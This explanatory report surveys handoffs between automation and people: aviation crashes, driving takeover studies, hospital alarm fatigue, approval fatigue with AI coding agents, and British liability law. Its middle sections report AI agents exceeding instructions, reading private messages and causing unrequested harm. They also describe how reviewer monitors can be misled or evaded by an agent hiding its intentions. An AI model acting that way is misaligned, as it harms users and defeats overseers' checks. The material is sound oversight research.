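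The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond promptly, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators, to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to develop design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require manufacturers to install those systems.

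A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design. For AI agents, the equivalent mistake would be to test one approval request on an otherwise empty screen and assume that users will answer just as well when it arrives with 20 other notifications.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle the automation's failures and whatever else it cannot do, which are often the hardest parts of the job.

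Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this remaining work. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only monitored a machine for years may perform like a beginner. Someone who has been controlling a process also knows its recent history and has some idea of what will happen next, whereas someone who steps in has to work this out under pressure. The more reliable the automation, the less often anyone practises, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training.

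The Air France 447 crash supports the claim about skill. The BEA found that crews lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and that training did not fill the gap. The co-pilots had probably never had much of that skill, so "erosion" may be the wrong word. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, in simulator sessions where they expected the warning.

The accident supports the argument about awareness less well, because the co-pilots had been paying attention to the flight. In the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, they had discussed turbulence, altered course and reduced speed. They did not know why it had disconnected, and a clear message about the airspeed fault might have helped them more than closer monitoring would have.

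The 737 MAX is a weak test of Bainbridge's argument because the pilots were already flying by hand when the automation intervened. They struggled to diagnose a fault amid several alerts.

Driving experiments support the argument about awareness, at least over short periods. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who did not have to monitor the road took 2.80 seconds on average to take over, compared with 2.14 for those who did. The difference may partly arise because the drivers who did not have to monitor faced less urgent tests and used handheld devices more. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the loss of skill, since a few minutes of automation cannot make anyone forget how to drive. To study that, researchers would need to follow people who had let a car do most of their driving for years.

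### Displays, training and earlier warnings

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that good design can compensate. Zhang and colleagues measured how several changes affected average takeover time, using studies that each compared two conditions.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |
| Request with vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |
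| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Longer time available | 1.35 s slower |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

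These gains are useful, but cars already have the first one, because Regulation 157 requires sound or vibration with the visual signal. Zhang and colleagues doubted that new types of request would achieve much more, and recommended preparing and training drivers instead. They also advised against letting drivers use handheld devices when takeovers might be urgent, a risk that shutting down on-board screens does not address.

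The benefit of practice may not last. Participants took over one second faster on their second attempt, but both attempts were usually part of the same experiment. Some owners could go months without a takeover request.

People who are warned earlier take over more slowly, as the last row shows, but one review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with more time also took over better. In several experiments, drivers with short time limits or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. A regulator that rewarded quick takeovers could therefore encourage late warnings.

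A change that shortens the average takeover time may also help slower drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with shorter average takeover times also tended to vary less, with a strong correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread. This correlation does not show what would happen to the very slowest people.

Better displays could show people why a handoff is happening, which a louder tone or stronger vibration cannot do. The Department for Transport's researchers recommended more specific information about each request. After Air France 447, the BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for the type of fault the crew had failed to diagnose. The NTSB records that the response was classified as "partially adequate" and that the recommendation was closed by February 2019.

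Extra information can also do harm. On Air France 447, the flight director's guidance bars disappeared and reappeared as the airspeed data changed, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thought the bars' reappearance might have made them seem trustworthy and the stall warning seem false. A display that guides the person taking over needs to show when its data are unreliable, or switch off.

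### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all the takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis came from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Times did not differ significantly between expensive simulators with moving platforms and simple ones, which is mildly reassuring, but participants in both know that they cannot be hurt. Zhang and colleagues thought that simulator studies probably show correctly what makes people faster or slower, even if the exact number of seconds is wrong.

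Participants also know that something will happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people experienced more than one condition, so after the first takeover they could expect another. A commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has no such reason to expect one. Each trial in the British experiment lasted minutes, and its report lists the short periods of self-driving as a limitation. Fatigue and alcohol could matter a great deal on real roads, but Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because many studies did not record it.

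Surprise is particularly hard to reproduce in a simulator. The BEA noted that airline trainees more or less know which failures they will face, so a session does not startle them as a real failure would. The Air France co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but their exercise did not include the long list of messages that appeared on the night. In that exercise and in Boeing's test of MCAS, the simulator could reproduce the aircraft's movement, but the people who wrote the scenario had left out much of what would confuse a crew.

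Cars approved under Regulation 157 could supply better evidence. Authorities with access to the recorders' logs could calculate how long real drivers take to respond, including the slowest one in a thousand. The developer of an AI agent could do the same with records of when approval requests arrived and when users answered. Researchers would have to look at what the person did next to find out whether they had understood the situation.

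## What happens when machines ask for attention too often?

People who receive many false or unimportant alerts begin to ignore them, and then miss the few that matter. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes a 60-year-old man who died after a delayed response in intensive care in 2010. His rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen both set off alarms, but staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

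Users of AI agents can start to approve requests by reflex in much the same way, and figures published in 2026 suggest that many already do.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every patient-monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors at the 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The rate of audible alarms was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

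Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to sound. They judged 88.8% to be false. Even a patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. One patient, whose heart gave a weak signal in most of the sensors, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on one case. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, the rate for everyone else would still be about 80%.

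Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Guidelines do not recommend drugs for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, if it lasts less than 30 seconds. The monitors raised 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, of which 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device quickly ended each episode, accounted for 334 of those. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored all these alarms would nearly always have been right, but would have missed all 12 emergencies.

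### Slower responses and deaths

In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video recordings from a children's hospital to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms, whereas Drew and colleagues had only counted alarms. The more unimportant alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. A hectic shift could cause both the alarms and the delays, so this does not prove that fatigue slowed the nurses. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but they have not established how strong the link is or agreed on how to measure fatigue.

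The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died and 13 suffered a permanent loss of function. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, so these are a small proportion of the real total. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Staff had wrongly switched alarms off in 36 of the events, but in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, so fewer alarms alone would not have prevented every death.

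One of the Commission's National Patient Safety Goals for 2014, NPSG.06.01.01, required hospitals to improve the safety of their alarm systems, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

When danger is rare, even an accurate detector will flag more safe cases than dangerous ones, so false alarms do not always mean the detector is bad.

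Suppose an AI agent makes 20,000 requests and 1 in 200 is dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous requests, but also flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 dangerous requests and 995 of the 19,900 safe ones. Of the 1,090 flagged requests, only about 9 in 100 are dangerous. In general, the dangerous share of flagged requests is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of all requests that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of safe requests that it flags by mistake. All of these numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

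| Change to the example | Requests flagged | Dangerous share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 8.7% |
| The detector catches 99% of dangerous requests | 1,094 | 9.0% |
| The detector flags only 0.5% of safe requests | About 195 | 49% |
| Only 1 request in 2,000 is dangerous | About 1,009 | 0.9% |

Cutting false flags makes a flag much more likely to be correct, while catching more of the dangerous requests barely helps. Manufacturers of patient monitors have a reason not to cut false alarms, since a missed emergency is worse than a needless beep. The last row shows that as the agent gets safer, its overseer has less reason to take any particular warning seriously, which is a version of Bainbridge's irony.

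### How often people approve agents' requests

An agent that asks about every action needs no detector, but in this example only 1 request in 200 involves a dangerous action, and the person has to find it. The person may also face many requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user who had to approve every action would answer around 40 requests.

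Claude Code asks for approval of only some actions, and users approve 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.5% of requests.

A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

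The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 requests sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with automatic screening, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that the requests are probably a poor safeguard even allowing for these problems.

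People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had far fewer requests to answer than a programmer might, and each request described the action in plain language. But the unrequested actions varied in seriousness. Of these participants, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let it read private messages.

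Requests to programmers are often much harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

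### How habits change with experience

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, because people were describing their own behaviour. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

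Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar change in usage records. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though these users may also interrupt more because they no longer stop mistakes beforehand. Interrupting works well for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but it is less useful once an agent has sent an email.

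### Removing and delaying hospital alarms

Some alarms look easy to remove. One patient in the San Francisco study had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody adjusted the alarm limit of 130. The low limit and repeated alerts about the patient's persistent irregular rhythm produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues say the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alert into a silent message.

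A delay can remove alarms for problems that quickly correct themselves. A 16-bed cardiac unit in the same study had 6,196 alarms for changes in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood flow. A change must last at least a minute to count as a sign of poor blood flow, and only 9% did. A one-minute delay would therefore have removed about nine in ten of these alarms, but the monitors would have reported the real problems a minute later.

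These are calculations from past data, and results in practice have been less impressive. Another intensive care unit switched off various low-value alarms, added a ten-second delay to its blood-oxygen alarm, changed several default limits and gave its nurses standard training. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* concluded that these steps were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

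Switching off an alarm also risks missing a real event. That unit disabled its alarm for pauses in the heartbeat. In San Francisco, 88% of pause alarms were false, but 272 were real. The unit kept its alarm for a stopped heart, which would limit the danger, but the monitors would no longer alert staff to shorter pauses.

Training intensive-care nurses with a manual had a modest effect in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. The nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they had the manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant that a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to answer more than half of the alarms.

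Making alarms easier to assess seems more promising. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses wore a smartwatch that helped them decide which alarms needed attention. Their median response time to alarms requiring action fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3, and the longest from 63 minutes to 26. They also dealt with unimportant alarms faster, without spending significantly less time with patients. The priority levels in the IEC's alarm standard serve a similar purpose, but a nurse cannot tell from an alarm's priority whether it is false.

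### Replacing requests with automatic screening

Developers of AI agents have gone further than hospitals by letting software answer many of the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before it does anything outside it. A second AI agent now answers these requests instead of the user.

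In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have required the user's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found safer alternatives to four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Overall, the company reports about 200 times fewer interruptions.

In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3% of harmful agent actions that the user had not intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes mislead the reviewer, that it never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox, and that it cannot protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

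Anthropic tested its own screening software on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The software blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a human check of this quality would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still leaves 11% of the commands unblocked.

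Screening also did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version of the software on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The software missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded that switching to this system was arguably a step backwards for a user who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

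Evidence about actual harm is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

It also matters whether the software blocks an action or refers it to a person. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who had to answer all 18 requests. Fewer requests did not make participants more careful, although 18 may be too few to cause fatigue.

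In the earlier example, the detector flagged 95 dangerous requests. If it referred them to people who, like Anthropic's testers, refused only 13.6%, those people would stop about 13. If it blocked the requests itself, it would stop all 95, along with 995 safe ones. Blocking is therefore practical only if stopping a safe request does little harm, for instance because the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

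### Standing rules and grouped requests

Users can also set rules in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups, yet its members felt as much in control as the others.

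"Never" would have worked well for private information, because no task required any. Only ten of 35 people chose "Never", perhaps because they could not know what the agent would need. Narrower rules, such as one for each recipient or amount, might be easier to commit to.

Grouping requests looks more promising, but the evidence is indirect. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they think about the plans. However, they may reject many plans as a matter of taste, and the figure does not show whether they would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

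### Approvals as evidence of oversight

If a law counted each approval as human oversight, it would count the 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers who let a dangerous command through as having overseen it. Such a law would also encourage developers to ask for approval more often, since each extra click would add to their record of compliance. Judging by the same test, users would then catch fewer dangerous commands.

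A log of approvals proves only that a request appeared and somebody accepted it. To test whether the requests protect anyone, a regulator could ask developers to plant requests that look dangerous but are harmless, as Anthropic did, and report how many users refuse them. The refusal rate would depend on how obvious the apparent danger was, so the regulator would need to set or inspect the test requests.

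Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Someone who has accepted 30 requests to delete files has not necessarily agreed to the 31st.

Requests are probably most useful when they are rare and concern actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems were irreversible, or about one in 125. Its own model classified the actions, mostly without information about what happened afterwards, so the true share may be different. But a user who received one request for every 125 actions could give it much more attention than a constant stream of requests.

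Anthropic made screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A law that required a person to approve every action would reverse this. The evidence so far suggests that dangerous commands would then get through more often, at least with coding agents.

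## Who is responsible while control changes hands?

Lawmakers have to decide whether the user or the developer is responsible for the damage when a tired user approves an AI agent's dangerous command. They have already faced a similar choice with cars and aircraft. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will free the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how the car drives itself, until a set time after a transition demand to take control. German law requires that person to notice some problems without a demand. In aviation, the pilot in command stays responsible whether or not the autopilot is flying.

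### The user-in-charge

Under the British Act, a person becomes the "user-in-charge" when the government has authorised the car to drive itself with a user-in-charge on board, the self-driving feature is on, and the person is in a position to control the car but is not doing so. Despite the name, this person is not in charge of the driving and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light.

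The idea came from two official law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which explained their reasoning in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it, and once their attention has wandered they have little ability to respond. The Commissions concluded that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems while passively monitoring. They also wanted a sharp line between cars that need a person's attention and cars that do not, so that people would know which kind they were in.

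The immunity covers only the driving. The user still needs a licence and must be sober, awake and in the driving seat, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on how to put the Act into practice. The user may watch a built-in screen but not use a phone. Users are also responsible for unpaid tolls, for where the car is parked after they leave it, and for how it drives if they have tampered with its equipment so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. Someone who moves to the back seat stops being the user-in-charge, but the law still treats them as the driver until another person takes over or the feature switches off.

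The immunity outlasts the handoff in one respect. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier and the user grabs the wheel a second before impact. The user commits no offence if the crash results from what the car did and the user, after taking over, drove as well as a careful and competent driver could. This provision is sensible because recordings from assisted cars show that danger often peaks just after a driver takes over.

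### When the immunity ends

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the time that a user has to respond the "transition period". The government must set requirements designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
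- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- a further signal tells the user that the period has ended;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

The user's immunity ends when the period ends, even if the user has not touched the controls. The time allowance in Regulation 157 binds only the car, but the period in the British Act also sets a deadline for the person. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took 25.7 seconds to take control. With a ten-second period, that driver would have lost the immunity nearly 16 seconds earlier.

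The user keeps the immunity even after the deadline if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unanswered demand. An unresponsive user is therefore liable only for offences that occur although the car deals with the demand safely, which might include stopping where stopping is illegal.

The Act does not fix the length of the period. The two Law Commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need, and wanted the company to justify its choice to the regulator. The Department for Transport has since asked whether the rules should state a minimum and whether it should vary with the situation or the user.

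In court, users who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the period had not run out after a valid demand. A user who argues that the car mishandled an unanswered demand need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of this evidence will probably come from the car's event record, so a defence may depend on data from a device the manufacturer designed.

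### What the company answers for

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive itself safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence to do the job.

If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the company to make changes, require it to compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation. But the company does not commit the driving offence in the user's place. The Law Commissions recommended treating these incidents as regulatory matters, focusing on finding out what happened and preventing a repeat. So where a human driver could go to prison, a company might instead be fined and lose its permission to operate.

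The company can, however, commit a crime by giving the government false or misleading safety information, or by failing to provide safety information the government has required. The offence carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if proper disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the offence also commits it. So does the individual the company has nominated as responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions.

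A 2018 Act deals with compensation separately. The car's insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove fault, then tries to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The user can be one of the victims. The insurer may owe less if the injured person contributed to the accident, for example by not installing a software update.

### Britain in late 2026

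No motorist has this protection yet. The government cannot authorise a self-driving car under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and without authorised cars there are no users-in-charge. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the statement would come before it in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

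Part of the Act is already in effect. Since 15 May 2026 the government has been able to grant permits for taxi-like and bus-like services in self-driving vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). When Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they instead licensed their cars under the older private hire rules, as Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software is driving. In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no city in Europe yet had a fully autonomous passenger service.

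The people in London's self-driving cars today have full legal responsibility for a job that the Law Commissions thought humans do badly.

### German drivers and pilots in command

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow drivers to turn their attention away from the road while the car drives itself. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to. They must also take over if they realise, or ought to realise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for automated driving no longer exist. A person who switches the system on still counts as the driver while it steers.

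The Law Commissions rejected the second duty for Britain, along with a French rule that users must respond to emergency vehicles. They argued that such exceptions demand too much of someone who has been told not to pay attention. A user may be deaf or playing loud music when a siren sounds, and even fully engaged drivers often fail to control a car after a tyre bursts.

For AI agents, the British approach seems safer as a general rule, because a user who has closed the app cannot see that anything is wrong. The German rule has some merit, since a driver who sees smoke pouring from the bonnet should respond even if no warning symbol has lit up. But a court decides what was obvious after the crash, and hindsight makes nearly everything look obvious. A narrow version of the German duty could still apply to users who actually know that something is wrong, such as one who has read a bank's fraud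 alert and leaves the agent running.

Aviation law keeps responsibility with the pilot in command throughout the flight instead of dividing it by time. Under US regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation, and engaging the autopilot does not change this. The pilot may also break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and so has legal authority to act as well as responsibility for the flight.

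This rule's advantage is that nobody has to establish afterwards who was in control at a particular second. But it depends on a trained person at work in the aircraft who can disconnect the automation at once. Even then, legal authority may give pilots little practical control. The pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed had final authority over the aircraft but could not learn from its manuals that MCAS existed.

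### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

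The lawyer Nanda Min Htin applies the argument to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. According to Htin, social workers who use software to assess risks to children can be blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Htin's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to supervise the automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. To avoid needless emergency stops, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car reacted to an imminent collision.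 An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late to hand control to Vasquez.

The Board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a mobile phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The Board also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

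Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

This outcome partly fits Elish's argument, since only the person in the seat faced a criminal court for a failure that the company's design and management had helped to cause. But Vasquez had working brakes and was paid to watch the road, and the Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The argument that the driver barely had control depends on the claim that hardly anyone could have stayed attentive in that job for long. The evidence on passive monitoring gives that claim some support, but it does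 not excuse looking at a phone. Htin goes too far in writing that the charge absolved the automation of its failures, because the investigators described those failures publicly.

The British Act would not have helped Vasquez. Under the Act, a car does not travel "autonomously" if an individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The immunity therefore covers people who are allowed to look away, but not supervisors whose task is to keep watching. Many users of AI agents are in the same position as those supervisors.

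### Grading liability by autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes applying the British model to AI agents. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At the highest, the agent decides what to do and acts with minimal human involvement, and liability moves largely to the developer and other companies that supplied the technology. Courts would use the levels to judge what care each party should have taken. Interface also suggests that level 5 agents might be risky enough for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

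The brief incorrectly describes users as liable under the British Act when they are "in charge" of the vehicle. The user-in-charge is the person the Act protects. The broader principle still holds, because the Act does move responsibility away from people who are not controlling the car.

It is harder to decide what level an agent is at. The same product may read email freely, ask before it sends any and refuse to touch a bank account, so a single level for the whole product would be wrong for some of its actions. Interface puts level 3 on the user's side in one passage and in the transition towards the developer in another. It would probably be better to grade each action by what the user could realistically have seen and stopped.

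Interface expects graded liability to encourage useful controls. If the heaviest duties applied to level 5 agents, developers might prefer to build agents that stop for approval before a payment. But a developer could also add approval requests just to move its product down a level. If a court then treated reflexive clicks on those requests as control, the user would become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

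Cars also go through an authorisation process that agents do not. Interface accepts that, without one, agent users bear more responsibility for choosing a suitable product and developers bear more for explaining what it can do. The car regime is also unproven. When Interface published its brief, there was little evidence of how the Act would affect anyone's behaviour, and there is still little because no cars have been authorised.

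### An overseer who cannot oversee

Htin starts from negligence, the area of law that requires people to take reasonable care, and argues that rules such as the EU AI Act require someone to oversee a system without ensuring that they can. American courts sometimes test reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

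where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Htin's example is a hospital tool that finds tumours from patterns no human eye can see. Asking a doctor to check its output by eye makes B practically infinite, so the doctor is not negligent for failing to do it. The patient then needs a claim against somebody else.

The formula also applies when people can check an agent's work but do it badly. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's payments is wrong and would lose $5,000, an expected loss of $5 per payment. If checking a payment costs $1 of the user's time and always works, a user who skips the check is careless. But if the user would catch only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the check prevents $0.68 of loss per payment and is not worth $1. Software that caught 89% would prevent $4.45. The case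 for negligence would then be much stronger against a developer that left the software out than against a user who approved a payment too quickly. The payment figures are invented, and results from coding commands may not apply to payments, but a court could ask for actual figures.

Htin would place duties on both the developer and the organisation that deploys the system. The deployer would have to design the overseer's task around what people can do and train overseers for the system's failures. It might also deliberately slow overseers down, for instance by having judges write out their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

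That last defence is the weak point, because a developer could complete every document in a risk-management standard and still release an agent whose approval requests nobody reads. Evidence of how often real users refuse bad requests would be a better defence. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development, whereas Interface is open to strict liability for the most autonomous agents.

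### Would protected users take less care?

If users bear less liability as an agent becomes more autonomous, they may hand risky jobs to the most autonomous agent available and stop paying attention. Interface raises this objection to its own proposal and replies that neither side should be entirely free of liability. Users would still have to take care in choosing an agent, deciding whether to use it for a task and supervising it where they can.

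The British Act shows how a law could draw that line. It protects users from liability for driving that the car does itself, but leaves them responsible for their own fitness to drive, for tampering and for ignoring a valid demand to take over. A user of an agent could similarly remain liable for asking it to do something unlawful, or for giving it access to a company's whole bank account to pay one bill. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because a car can drive itself only in the places and conditions its authorisation specifies, whereas a careless user can give a general-purpose agent almost any task.

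### A timeline for one request

Suppose a shop's agent reorders stock under a standing permission. At 10:00 it asks the owner to approve a $4,000 deposit to a new supplier and requests an answer by noon. The table compares a possible division of liability with the British rules on offences arising from how a car is driven.

| Stage | Self-driving car in Britain | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00: no request yet | The company answers to the regulator; the user is immune | The developer answers for how the agent does the work; the owner answers for the task and the permissions |
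| 10:00 to noon: waiting | No change | The developer answers if the agent pays without a reply |
| Noon: no answer | The user loses the immunity, unless the car fails to deal safely with the situation | The developer still answers if the agent pays |
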